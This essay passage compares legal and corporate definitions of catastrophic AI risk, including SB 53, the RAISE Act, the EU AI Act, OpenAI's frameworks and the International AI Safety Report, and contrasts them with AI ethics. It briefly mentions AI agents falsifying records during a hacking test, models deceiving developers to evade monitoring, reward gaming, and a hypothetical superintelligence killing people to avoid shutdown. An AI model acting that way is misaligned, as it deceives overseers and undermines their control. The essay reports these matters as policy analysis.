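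He agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he wanted a law based on evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing. He also pointed to more than a dozen bills on specific, known AI risks that he had signed in the previous 30 days.

Governor Newsom's main objection to SB 1047 is hard to reconcile with SB 53, which he signed a year later. SB 53 still identifies frontier models by computing power, with the same threshold of 10^26 operations in training, regardless of whether a model is used in a high-risk setting such as a hospital. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller developers might pose significant catastrophic risks in future and that this might require further legislation. The bigger changes were to developers' duties, which are now mostly to publish plans and report incidents.

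### From 100 deaths to 50

SB 53 changed a good deal before it passed. In July 2025 the threshold was more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). By September it was more than 50, a change that on its own made the definition wider.

Nearly every other change made it narrower. The July draft covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", so deaths in separate incidents could have counted together. It included models that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", so a cyberattack would have counted even if a human attacker supervised the model. It also included any serious or violent felony that a model committed with limited human intervention. In September, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described these and other changes as a response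 to opponents' concerns, and listed the exclusions for public information, share values and federal activity among the additions.

Halving the casualty threshold affects incidents with 51 to 100 victims. The drug pumps, with 60 deaths, and the supervised ransomware, with 70, would both have fallen short of the July threshold. Removing assisted cyber-attacks can exclude incidents of any size, so a supervised attack that killed 10,000 people would have counted in July but may not count now.

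### New York and Illinois

New York passed its RAISE Act in June 2025 with a different definition, which it later replaced. The original text required the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property, according to the New York State Senate. The harm had to come from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or from serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human intervention. The text had no separate category for a model that evades control. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* also contains a rule on intervening human acts, one of the few attempts to put such a rule into an AI law. Harm inflicted by an intervening person counts as resulting from the developer's activities only if those activities met further conditions.

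The governor signed the act on 19 December 2025 and the changes she had negotiated on 27 March 2026. The changes take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, adopts California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word, including the single-incident requirement and the exclusions. The definition no longer includes the clause on intervening human acts, but the act's section on penalties preserves a large developer's right to argue that another person or factor was responsible for the harm.

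Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also copies California. This helps developers that have to comply in several states, since they need only one list of catastrophic risks, but it also means all three texts share the same gaps. If "single incident" turns out to exclude something important, it will be excluded in California, New York and Illinois.

A rival Illinois bill, SB 3444, instead uses its definition to shield developers from liability. The bill, titled the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, defines critical harm as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage to rights in property. The harm does not have to happen in a single incident, but it must come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a crime that a model commits without meaningful human intervention. Developers would be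 protected if they did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report.

A lower threshold makes developers plan for more kinds of harm under SB 53, but under SB 3444 it would free them from liability for more kinds. If an unsupervised agent criminally killed 99 people, the victims' families could sue under ordinary law, but if it killed 100, the developer might be immune. Supporters could reply that companies most need protection from claims too large to insure against. Even so, a company would have an odd incentive to show that its model had hurt at least 100 people.

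| Law or proposal | Casualties | Damage | Can separate incidents count together? | Does a cyber-attack that a person directs count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million, except for weapons | Yes, in some cases | Yes, on critical infrastructure |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | Yes, within one scheme or course of conduct | Yes |
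| SB 53 as enacted, amended RAISE Act, SB 315 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | No | Probably not |
| RAISE Act before amendment | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | Not ruled out | Doubtful |
| SB 3444 | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | Not ruled out | Doubtful |
| EU code of practice | No number | No number | Not ruled out | Yes, if large-scale |

### The European Union's systemic risks

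The EU AI Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The impact may come from a model's reach, or from its effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole". The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or dollars in damage, and injury is one of several effects it covers.

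The code of practice that accompanies the Act names four systemic risks that every developer that signs up must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber operations; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation means strategically distorting what people believe or do, through persuasion or deception aimed at large populations or important decision-makers. Developers must also look for other systemic risks themselves.

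Manipulation does not fit any part of the narrow definition. It usually injures nobody, works through the choices of the people it influences, and is not one of the four routes. An AI campaign that used false personal messages to keep a million people from voting could count as a systemic risk in Europe but fall outside SB 53.

Because the EU standard has no number, it can cover the drug pumps and an attack that kills exactly 50 people. But it is harder to apply, because two careful people may disagree about whether an effect on society is significant, while a developer can count whether more than 50 people have died. The American thresholds avoid that disagreement, though the five incidents show that they cause others.

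### Incidents that developers must report

Besides catastrophic risks, SB 53 defines the "critical safety incidents" that developers have to report, and here a single victim can be enough. The law lists four:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm;
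- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer in order to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, and outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

Each of the 60 drug pump deaths would probably be reportable as a loss of control, although together they may not amount to a catastrophe. The supervised ransomware would probably not be reportable, even with 70 deaths, because nobody lost control of the model.

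Only the clause on deception covers a near miss. Under the broader July 2025 draft of SB 53, the theft of a model's weights was reportable even if nobody was harmed, as was a loss of control that caused only financial loss or property damage.

The September version narrowed several of these categories to events that actually cause harm. A little of the older approach remains in the law's whistleblower protections, which also treat the theft of weights as an incident if it leads to property damage.

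The attack on Hugging Face caused no known injuries, so it could be reportable only as deception. The small falsifications that METR found in the agents' records support reporting it, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deceit towards the company. But the falsifications would also have to demonstrate a materially increased risk of a catastrophe. Outsiders may never learn whether OpenAI filed a report, because California exempts these reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027.

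SB 1047 would have covered any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm in one of several ways, such as a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", even if no one was injured. The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident does require harm, but a single death is enough, and so is a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights. It also includes harm that an AI system leads to "directly or indirectly", so unlike the narrow definition of AI safety, it doesn't require the harm to be direct.

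### Company thresholds

AI companies had written their own thresholds before these laws existed, and some are much higher than the legal ones. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for testing models for dangerous abilities, has since April 2025 aimed to prevent "severe harm". By OpenAI's definition, this means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars.

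If "thousands" means at least 2,000, OpenAI's threshold for casualties is about 40 times California's. Its threshold for damage is at least 200 times as high, although OpenAI counts "economic damage," which is broader than property damage and would include lost sales. An AI agent that repeated the NotPetya attack, which caused an estimated $10 billion in losses, might far exceed California's threshold but do only a twentieth of the damage needed to meet OpenAI's.

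The gap is smaller in practice than these ratios suggest. OpenAI uses its threshold to decide which abilities to track, and a model that can help someone kill thousands can generally also help someone kill sixty. Safeguards against the larger attack should also reduce the risk of the smaller one. The threshold matters more for a danger that could plausibly kill hundreds of people but never thousands, because the company could leave such a danger out of the framework.

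Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 covered only catastrophic outcomes that were "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people would feel the effects at once or have no feasible way to put them right. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 contains the same condition. The condition makes sense for a policy on releasing models, because a company can still correct a slow and reversible harm after release. It also excludes many of the effects people worry AI will have on jobs or the news.

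Because the condition uses the word "or", a slow harm can meet it if nobody can reverse the harm. Gradual disempowerment would take years, but Kulveit and colleagues consider it effectively irreversible, so it might meet this condition. It would also have to meet the others, including one on severity that OpenAI expresses in deaths and dollars.

### How persuasion left and came back

In December 2023, OpenAI published the first version of its framework, which tracked persuasion, a risk that kills nobody directly. Persuasion was one of four categories, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and it had its own scale from low to critical. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025. *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, a 2026 Future of Being Human paper by Andrew Maynard, describes this history. Maynard compared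 documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published since 2023. He rewrote the paper from a version he had produced with Fable 5, one of Anthropic's models.

OpenAI said that persuasion did not meet the criteria of its framework for specific severe harms, and that it would handle the risk through its usage policies and investigations of misuse. Maynard accepts that these measures were real but calls them discretionary, because OpenAI neither published thresholds nor committed to act when a model reached them. He describes a risk handled this way as "orphaned".

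In May 2026, OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework in response to SB 53 and the EU AI Act. It covers harmful manipulation, including influence operations and election interference, which is much of what the persuasion category had covered. OpenAI acknowledges that its approach to this risk is exploratory and less developed than its work on others. Maynard sees little sign that the danger had suddenly grown in the meantime, and thinks regulators had begun to influence the list of risks.

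OpenAI's own framework supports the account of persuasion's removal but leaves the reason less certain. It required a risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI stated that persuasion did not fit these criteria but did not specify which ones it failed. Persuasion could easily have failed the casualty threshold for severity, but it could also have failed on novelty, since propaganda is old, or on measurability, since it is difficult to measure how much a chatbot changes anyone's vote. The last criterion is a less likely explanation, because a country cannot easily undo an election.

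The credit Maynard gives California also needs qualifying. SB 53 may be why OpenAI had to publish a document on catastrophic risk, but manipulation is not among the three kinds of conduct in the law. Europe's code of practice explicitly includes manipulation. A company subject only to California's law could have left out political persuasion and still addressed every catastrophic risk the state defines.

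Maynard uses the four companies' documents to identify four filters that determine which risks companies include in the frameworks they write for themselves: measurability, severity, auditability and competitive cost. Bioweapons assistance passes the first three fairly easily because developers can test a model's knowledge of virology, the possible death toll is enormous, and an outside expert can check the results. Persuasion does worse on all three, and making a chatbot less persuasive might also make it less appealing to customers. Maynard uses the term "safety differential" for the difference between the risks a company selects and those regulators select for it.

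Persuasion does badly on all four filters, so the case fits them well but cannot distinguish their effects. Google DeepMind is an exception. In September 2025 it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, with a threshold for models that could change people's beliefs and behaviour enough to cause severe harm. Google faced the same difficulties of measurement and competition as OpenAI, which had dropped the category five months earlier.

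## What AI ethics and societal impact cover that the definition leaves out

Company policies on frontier models treat manipulation as a danger when it could cause severe harm, but people also object to uses of AI that cause little or no harm. Suppose the police use facial recognition to follow a woman to work every day for a year without legal authority, find nothing of interest and delete the records. She never learns of it and has arguably lost nothing, but the police still had no right to do it.

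A harm makes someone worse off. A wrong is treatment that is unfair or lacks legitimate authority, and it may not leave the person worse off. A societal effect is a change, good or bad, in work, politics or information. AI ethics is largely about wrongs and research on societal impact is about societal effects, though people in both fields also study harms. The narrow definition of AI safety covers only two kinds of harm, injury and death.

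### Six cases

Biased hiring is wrong and usually harmful. If a program marks down applications from women, a woman who would otherwise have got the job loses a salary. An unqualified woman who would have been rejected anyway loses nothing, but the program still scored her unfairly.

**Mass surveillance** is a wrong when the people who run it lack legitimate authority, and becomes a harm if they use the information to jail or blackmail someone. It can also have a societal effect. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) cites research in which people changed their behaviour because they believed someone might be watching.

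**Deepfake sexual images** harm and wrong the people they depict. *Safe and Effective Systems*, a chapter of the White House's 2022 AI guidance, notes that such images can affect victims' mental and physical health, so this case comes closest to bodily harm.

**Job loss** from automation harms the worker but does not usually wrong them, because an employer is normally entitled to buy a machine. It also affects the rest of society, since customers may get cheaper goods and other people may find new kinds of work.

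**Concentrated power** is a societal effect. Three companies could own all the most capable models without anyone being worse off yet, but this would lead to a wrong if the companies started making decisions that should belong to voters or courts.

**Declining news traffic** is a societal effect that benefits some people and harms others. When a search engine answers a question with an AI summary, the reader saves time but may not visit the website of the newspaper that did the reporting. The newspaper then loses advertising income, and eventually a town may have no reporter at its council meetings.

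| Case | Type | Why the narrow definition excludes it | Would it qualify if every kind of harm counted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring | Wrong, usually also a harm | No injury or death | No, because of the route |
| Mass surveillance | Wrong, sometimes also a harm | No injury or death | No, because of the route |
| Deepfake sexual images | Harm and wrong | Usually no bodily injury | No, because of the route |
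| Job loss | Harm and societal effect | No injury or death | No, because of the route and usually the long causal path |
| Concentrated power | Societal effect, possibly leading to wrongs | No injury or death | No, because of the route and the long causal path |
| Declining news traffic | Societal effect, with harm to publishers | No injury or death | No, because of the route and the long causal path |

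The restriction to injury and death is enough to exclude all six cases in their usual form. The list of routes matters more when unfair treatment kills someone. Nelson (2022), in *Remarks of Dr. Alondra Nelson at the White House Gathering on Technology*, mentioned patients whom a biased algorithm had blocked from receiving a life-saving organ transplant. If such a patient dies, the narrow definition still excludes the case, because the death did not come by any of the four routes. Nelson also mentioned parents who went to jail after a facial recognition tool misidentified them. They lost their liberty but not necessarily their health, so the restriction to injury and death excludes their cases.

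Assigning unfairness to AI ethics and death to AI safety therefore does not separate the two fields, because unfairness can determine who dies. The fairness of a hospital's transplant algorithm, for example, affects which patients live.

Even a broad definition leaves some things out. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's covers only *harms*, so it includes the case of the woman whom the police followed without her knowledge only if being wronged is itself a harm, which philosophers disagree about. It includes a societal effect only to the extent that the effect makes somebody worse off, and for news traffic or concentrated power this may take years to establish.

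### The Blueprint and the frontier-model bills

The Biden White House published the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* in October 2022. This nonbinding guide sets out five principles: safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and human alternatives. It applies to automated systems of any size that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical services.

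In a 2024 essay for Tech Policy Press, Victor Zhenyi Wang contrasts the Blueprint with California's SB 1047. He reads the Blueprint's safety principle as covering harms such as discrimination and bias, whereas the bill focused on mass casualties and great financial damage. He also says the Blueprint is largely about systems in normal use, while the bill was partly about malicious people who use a model in ways that most users never would.

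The examples in the White House chapter on safety support much of this reading. Automated moderation on social media silenced Black people who quoted racist messages to criticise them. An algorithm kept sending police back to neighbourhoods they already visited often, even when crime was higher elsewhere, because it learned from earlier arrests and its own predictions. A company's cameras penalised delivery drivers when other cars cut them off, so they missed out on bonuses. The chapter also asks developers to report error rates for each demographic group.

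But Wang's contrast needs qualifying, because the Blueprint gives discrimination a principle of its own, separate from safety, and deals with surveillance under data privacy. The safety principle also covers systems that are merely ineffective, and the White House does not specify which of its examples are unsafe and which are ineffective. The drivers' lost bonuses may be an example of a system that works badly rather than one that is unsafe. The White House did not need to decide whether a biased system was unsafe, discriminatory or both, because it calls its framework "purposefully overlapping". A law that attaches different duties to different kinds of risk has to classify such a system.

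A hiring program or an app that produces fake nude images can run on a much smaller model than the frontier-model bills cover, so the bills may exclude it regardless of the harm it causes. Even if a frontier model screened job applications, a rejected application would fall far below the bills' thresholds for casualties or damage.

Neither approach covers everything people mean by societal impact. The Blueprint's principles mostly concern systems that work badly, treat people unfairly or operate without their knowledge. An AI system that translates documents accurately, cheaply and with its users' consent could satisfy all five principles and still put thousands of translators out of work.

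Vice President Kamala Harris challenged the focus on catastrophe at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. When an abusive partner threatens a woman with explicit deepfake photographs, she asked, "is that not existential for her?" Wang takes her to be asking whom safety is for. A policy on human extinction treats humanity as one group, while discrimination and abuse affect some groups much more than others. Harris's question is a good argument for taking deepfakes seriously, but a weaker one for putting them in the same category as extinction, because she uses "existential" to mean the ruin of one person's life, and the remedies for the two have little in common.

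Wang describes AI safety as a "boundary object", a loose idea that lets groups work together without agreeing on exactly what it means, and he does not ask for a single definition. His example is President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, which dealt with civil rights, disruption to jobs, biosecurity and foreign actors' training of models under the heading of safe AI. The vagueness helped people with different aims support the order. The drawback, according to Wang, is that once safety can mean national security, limits on selling chips to China become a safety measure too, and it is harder to debate whether competition between the US and China makes anyone safer.

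### Three groups of risk in the International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides the risks of general-purpose AI into three groups:

- **Malicious use:** AI-generated content and criminal activity, influence and manipulation, cyber-attacks, and biological and chemical risks.
- **Malfunctions:** unreliable systems and loss of control.
- **Systemic risks:** effects on the labour market and risks to human autonomy.

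Three of these eight topics match the narrow definition's routes to harm: cyber-attacks, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control. Autonomous weapons are not among the eight. The topic on generated content and crime includes fake sexual images.

The Report uses "systemic" for risks that result from widespread use of AI across society and the economy. The EU AI Act uses the word differently. Under the Act, a biological attack can be a systemic risk, while the Report classifies it as malicious use.

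The two systemic topics, employment and human autonomy, both concern societal effects, and the evidence on them is mixed. Studies published before December 2025 found no effect on overall employment, but there were signs of lower demand for early-career workers in some exposed occupations, such as writing. Economists disagree about whether new jobs will make up for the losses. "Human autonomy" here means people's ability to make informed choices and act on them. Early evidence suggests that relying on AI can weaken critical thinking and encourage automation bias, a tendency to trust a system's output without enough scrutiny. Tens of millions of people use AI companion apps, and a small share of them show signs of greater loneliness and less contact with others.

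Automation bias affects human autonomy, but it can also contribute to the deaths that the narrow definition covers. An officer who trusts targeting software too readily may approve a deadly strike that a more sceptical officer would have stopped.

The 2026 edition is narrower than the first, from 2025, which also addressed bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the report, explains that after consultation the new edition concentrates on "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of what AI can do. It is meant to complement work on broader concerns, including that of a United Nations scientific panel. It does not argue that bias is unrelated to safety.

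| Case | Blueprint (2022) | SB 53 (2025) | *International AI Safety Report 2026* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring | Yes, mainly as discrimination | No | No, bias left the scope after 2025 |
| Mass surveillance | Yes, under data privacy | No | Not a main topic, and privacy left the scope after 2025 |
| Deepfake sexual images | Yes, under safety | No | Yes, under malicious use |
| Job loss | Not from systems that work well | No | Yes, under systemic risks |
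| Concentrated power | No principle of its own | No | Not a main topic |
| Declining news traffic | No | No | Not a main topic |

The Blueprint covers biased hiring but not job loss because it is about protecting rights, and a biased rejection violates a right, whereas ordinary redundancy generally does not. The Report does the reverse because it focuses on new and uncertain risks, and large-scale automation of office work is newer than biased software. Neither document ranks risks by the number of people they could injure.

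### What 383 papers are about

These documents record what governments and their advisers decided to include. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) instead examines what researchers publish, to test the view that work on AI safety is necessarily work on existential risk.

On 1 November 2023, the researchers searched two large databases of academic papers, Web of Science and Scopus. A paper had to mention AI or machine learning, along with a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They then narrowed the results with terms for the stages of a system's life, from design to removal. This produced 2,666 papers, and they found 117 more by following links between papers, starting from 11 influential works.

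The review excluded papers that were not mainly about AI, did not give a clear need for safe AI as a motive, or applied only to one narrow field. Screening titles and abstracts and then full texts left 383 papers, about one in seven. The review labelled each one by the risk it addressed and the method it used.

The most common of their eight types of risk was "noise and outliers", which includes an image classifier that fails when a photograph is blurred. Other types included poor monitoring, badly specified goals and attacks that fool a system. The least common was undesirable behaviour, such as an agent that games its own reward or resists correction. This type includes the papers on existential risk. Kasirzadeh (2025), who summarises the results for a wider audience in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, writes that only "a very small fraction" of the papers dealt explicitly with extinction,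 but does not give an exact figure. Roughly two-thirds of the papers, or about 255, proposed or tested concrete remedies.

The search terms shaped these results. "Robust" is a common word in machine learning, so it brought in a lot of work on accuracy and reliability, although the requirement about motive removed some of it. The search did not include "fair", "bias" or "discrimination", so it cannot measure how much research on those subjects people regard as AI safety. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they largely left out preprints, which researchers post before peer review, and online forums such as LessWrong, where much of the discussion of extinction takes place. The review also ended before most of the research on the AI agents that caused alarm in 2026.

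The review is good evidence that most peer-reviewed work on AI safety is not about extinction. It is weaker evidence for a definition that includes job loss or concentrated power, because the variety it found is mostly among engineering topics. It lists privacy violations under poor monitoring and badly specified goals, but Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh leave open how to combine social and political questions with technical safety. Their results are a more immediate problem for the list of four routes. For example, a car can fail to detect a pedestrian because a photograph is blurred, and the narrow definition excludes most accidents of this kind, even fatal ones.

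For a later survey, a team at University College London approached more than 4,000 AI researchers. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes the survey and answers the title's question with "Our survey suggests not". What researchers fear may differ from how they define safety, since a person can doubt that AI will cause extinction and still use "AI safety" to mean preventing it.

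### Accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh argues that many social harms, such as those from biased algorithms, could together cause a catastrophe, so social harm and extinction-level risk may not be separate problems. The usual account of existential risk from AI is "decisive", meaning that one sudden event, typically the act of a superintelligent system, kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. In Nick Bostrom's thought experiment, for example, a superintelligence told to make paperclips kills people so that they cannot switch it off, and uses their bodies as raw material.

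In the "accumulative" account, smaller disruptions weaken society over time until some event causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh explains the process with systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. A disturbance spreads from one part to others, feedback makes it larger, and past a tipping point the whole system changes abruptly. Power grids can fail this way, when the loss of one station overloads others.

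Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. AI-generated falsehoods have made public debate almost impossible, governments watch their citizens constantly, and discriminatory profiling is common. Nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025 have disappeared, and a handful of technology companies control the most capable AI. Then an AI-driven cyber-attack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer trust the news or one another, and governments are too busy at home to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

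A simple formula separates the attack from the conditions that make it so destructive:

P(collapse) = P(trigger) × P(collapse, given the trigger)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of such an attack is 1 in 100 each year, and that an attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing collapse in a healthy society but a 1 in 100 chance in one weakened by surveillance, job loss and distrust. The yearly risk of collapse is then 1 in 1,000,000 for the healthy society and 1 in 10,000 for the weakened one, which is a hundred times higher even though the attack is equally likely in both. This simplifies Kasirzadeh's account, in which the disruptions can also worsen one another and produce new triggers.

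The narrow definition covers the cyber-attack that triggers this scenario and the deaths of hospital patients who lose power. It leaves out the years of lost jobs and lost trust that turn a blackout into a war. A government that used the definition to decide what to prevent would sensibly protect the grid, but would have no reason to consider why people cannot cope without it.

Whether this makes the boundary unstable depends on why someone chose it. The word "directly" still excludes the erosion of trust and gradual disempowerment. But the definition also covers hazards, such as the attack on Hugging Face. If a hazard is anything that makes later deaths more likely, then mass surveillance is a hazard whenever it leaves a society less able to survive a crisis. Excluding it requires a limit on how far removed a hazard can be from the eventual injury. Someone who chose the narrow definition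 because it seemed to include the largest death tolls has a reason to extend it, but someone who chose it to give engineers a list of things to test does not.

Even if the boundary moved, it would still exclude many concerns of AI ethics. Kasirzadeh notes that not all social or ethical risks have existential implications. The hiring program's unfair judgment of the unqualified applicant and the police's secret surveillance of the woman may have no effect on whether society survives a blackout. Many ethicists would add that discrimination is wrong even when society is in no danger of collapse. Including accumulative risk therefore brings AI safety closer to the study of societal impact than to the study of wrongs.

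Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and that COVID-19 began in one region and soon disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows how quickly disruption can spread, but most economies recovered, so it is poor evidence that a collapse would be permanent and therefore existential.

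Another objection is that nobody could track or predict so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh answers that this complexity makes the account more realistic than the paperclip story, and calls for simulations and for monitoring for early warning signs. But realism does not make a theory easier to test, and Kasirzadeh leaves the values of the critical thresholds to later work. Kasirzadeh also sees no inherent reason to consider the accumulative account less plausible than the decisive one. This claim is modest because it compares two scenarios that have never happened and gives no probability for either.

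Kasirzadeh proposes central controls for decisive risks, similar to those on nuclear weapons, and a network of monitoring bodies for accumulative risks. Each body would watch one sector and share what it finds, much as financial regulators look for weaknesses across many banks. Under this proposal, a labour ministry that recorded falling demand for young writers would be contributing evidence about catastrophic risk, although nobody yet knows how large the fall would have to be to matter.

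## Arguments for a narrow and for a broad definition

People who agree that biased software, job losses and engineered pathogens are all serious problems can still disagree about whether to call them all "AI safety". Much of the argument over the definition is about its practical effects. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that a field's boundaries influence what its researchers read, whom they work with, which projects get money and which experts politicians consult.

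### Different names for different problems

Yudkowsky wants one name for the project of stopping AI from killing everyone and another for getting banks' AI systems to make fair loans. He told Semafor in 2024 that it is usually wiser to think about different problems differently. His argument assumes that the two problems have little in common and that a shared name makes people think less clearly about both.

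The first assumption is reasonable for bank loans but not for every problem that a broad definition would add. Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe that language models produce hate speech and instructions for making bombs because their training text contained both. A developer can reduce both at once by filtering the training data.

The second assumption, that different remedies call for different names, would make the narrow definition too broad as well, because its four routes have different remedies. Governments can restrict autonomous drones by treaty, hospitals can prepare for ransomware by keeping backups, and companies that sell synthetic DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with existential risk, comes close to accepting this when he advises people who are worried about deepfakes to talk about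 deepfakes. His advice is sensible, but it applies to umbrella terms in general and is no reason to prefer one that covers pathogens and leaves out deepfakes.

Yudkowsky also guesses that people who work on AI bias are broadening the term to stop efforts to prevent extinction. Semafor reports no evidence for this beyond his remark that most of them have been very scornful of extinction risk. Critics on the other side accuse AI companies of talking about extinction to distract people from current harms. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, responds with a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation. Over half of them saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The survey is good evidence that the worry is sincere and extends well beyond the companies. It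 does not show that the worry is correct, and even a sincere warning can draw attention away from other harms.

### What one agency can handle

Reed Albergotti, Semafor's technology editor, compares AI safety to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American regulator that protects workers from physical harm. He asks readers to imagine that OSHA also had to prevent discrimination, retrain people who had lost their jobs and cut carbon emissions. He argues that one term should not cover every effect of AI because no agency or profession could handle them all.

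Albergotti is right about capacity, but his conclusion also assumes that problems with the same name go to the same agency, which they often do not. In American workplaces, OSHA handles injuries and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission handles discrimination, although both are part of employment law. A government could likewise define AI safety broadly and divide the work among regulators. It might instead create one small AI safety office and give it all the work, as Albergotti fears.

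The comparison also fits the narrow definition poorly. OSHA covers falls, burns and faulty machinery, as well as asbestos, which can take decades to kill. An AI regulator with a similar mandate would investigate car crashes and slow illnesses along with drones and pathogens. Albergotti's example therefore supports the restriction to physical harm, but not the requirement of directness or the list of four routes.

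### Contested questions and political support

Another worry is that AI safety will lose political support if it is defined broadly. On this view, preventing mass death needs backing from both parties, and contested social questions will drive one of them away. Someone who attended a March 2024 meeting of a committee that advises the White House told Semafor that because content moderation is inherently political and bioweapons are not, combining them could make conservatives see all of AI safety as "woke AI". Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, was already complaining that the confusion of terms helped people obsessed with diversity.

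Nelson disagreed that the broader agenda was so divisive. She said that action on teenagers' mental health, consumer fraud against older people and the surveillance of workers had some support in both parties. Both sides were choosing convenient examples, since the ethnic mix of generated images is among the most divisive subjects under the broad definition and fraud against older people is among the least.

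Later events have partly tested the argument. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. By then the word "safety" put off some politicians, but Vance was contrasting it with opportunity, so his remark does not show that diversity was the reason.

The backlash of September 2026 is harder to reconcile with the argument, because warning about superintelligence and human extinction evidently did not protect people from partisan attack. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) describes how, after Coxon's resignation, social media accounts accused people who warn about AI of promoting left-wing or globalist agendas. Texas Public Radio quotes a Defense Department post that called for "Americanism, not effective altruism". Effective altruism is a philanthropic movement that funds much of the work on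 existential risk.

In the same month, social questions helped bring opponents together. Steve Bannon, a former strategist for President Trump, joined the socialist senator Bernie Sanders at a conference in Washington to call for significant restrictions on AI. Bannon's part of the right worries about jobs, child safety and the political power of technology companies. He and Sanders disagreed on remedies. Sanders wanted an immediate pause, a permanent ban on superintelligence and a treaty with China, while Bannon wanted to slow development, create a national regulator and keep American AI technology out of China.

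A defender of the narrow definition can answer that years of broad use had already damaged the word by 2026, though nobody can check what would have happened without that use. Johnston argues instead that industry insiders and political groups amplified the backlash because they want AI to stay unregulated. If he is right, they would probably resist any definition that led to regulation.

### Which meaning came first

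Nelson denies that anyone has broadened the term. She told Semafor that academic researchers first worked out what safe algorithmic systems require, and that trust and safety teams at technology companies built on their work. This early work used a broad definition. In her account, Britain's AI Safety Institute then tried to narrow the subject to technical questions about advanced future AI, while Vice President Harris's speech in the same period kept American policy broad. If this history is right, supporters of a narrow definition have to justify a change.

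The evidence supports Nelson's account of the research better than her account of the phrase "AI safety." Researchers did study unsafe and unfair algorithms before the British institute existed. But Semafor reports that for most of the preceding decade, "AI safety" was the informal term of a small group worried about catastrophe, and that people who worked on bias and surveillance saw themselves as belonging to separate fields. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would benefit from Nelson's version, yet they write that the catastrophic meaning is as old as the phrase. Torres, who is hostile to the field, also traces the phrase to existential risk. Their agreement is more credible because none of them has a reason to favor the narrow definition.

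Even if one definition came first, that would not make it the best. The engineering sense of "safety" is older than both the narrow and the broad definitions, and it differs from each of them.

### Method and scope

Lazar and Nelson (2023) made the best-known case for a broader approach in *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science*. At the time, Britain was putting £100 million into a taskforce on general-purpose models, and large AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing systems. Lazar and Nelson concluded that the prevailing technical research was inadequate and that only a "sociotechnical" approach could truly limit the dangers. Lazar explains in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* that this approach considers an AI system's risks in the context of the wider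 social and technical systems it belongs to.

This is a claim about method, and someone who uses the narrow definition can accept it. Whether ransomware kills a patient depends partly on whether the hospital can keep working from paper records, which a researcher cannot learn by studying only the AI model.

Lazar and Nelson also make a claim about scope. In a passage quoted by Semafor, they argue that people use unchecked digital technology to pursue power and profit at the expense of human rights, social justice and democracy, and that safety includes reducing the risks to those values. This claim does not follow from their claim about method, because a researcher could study managers, hospitals and commercial incentives in detail and still count only deaths and injuries.

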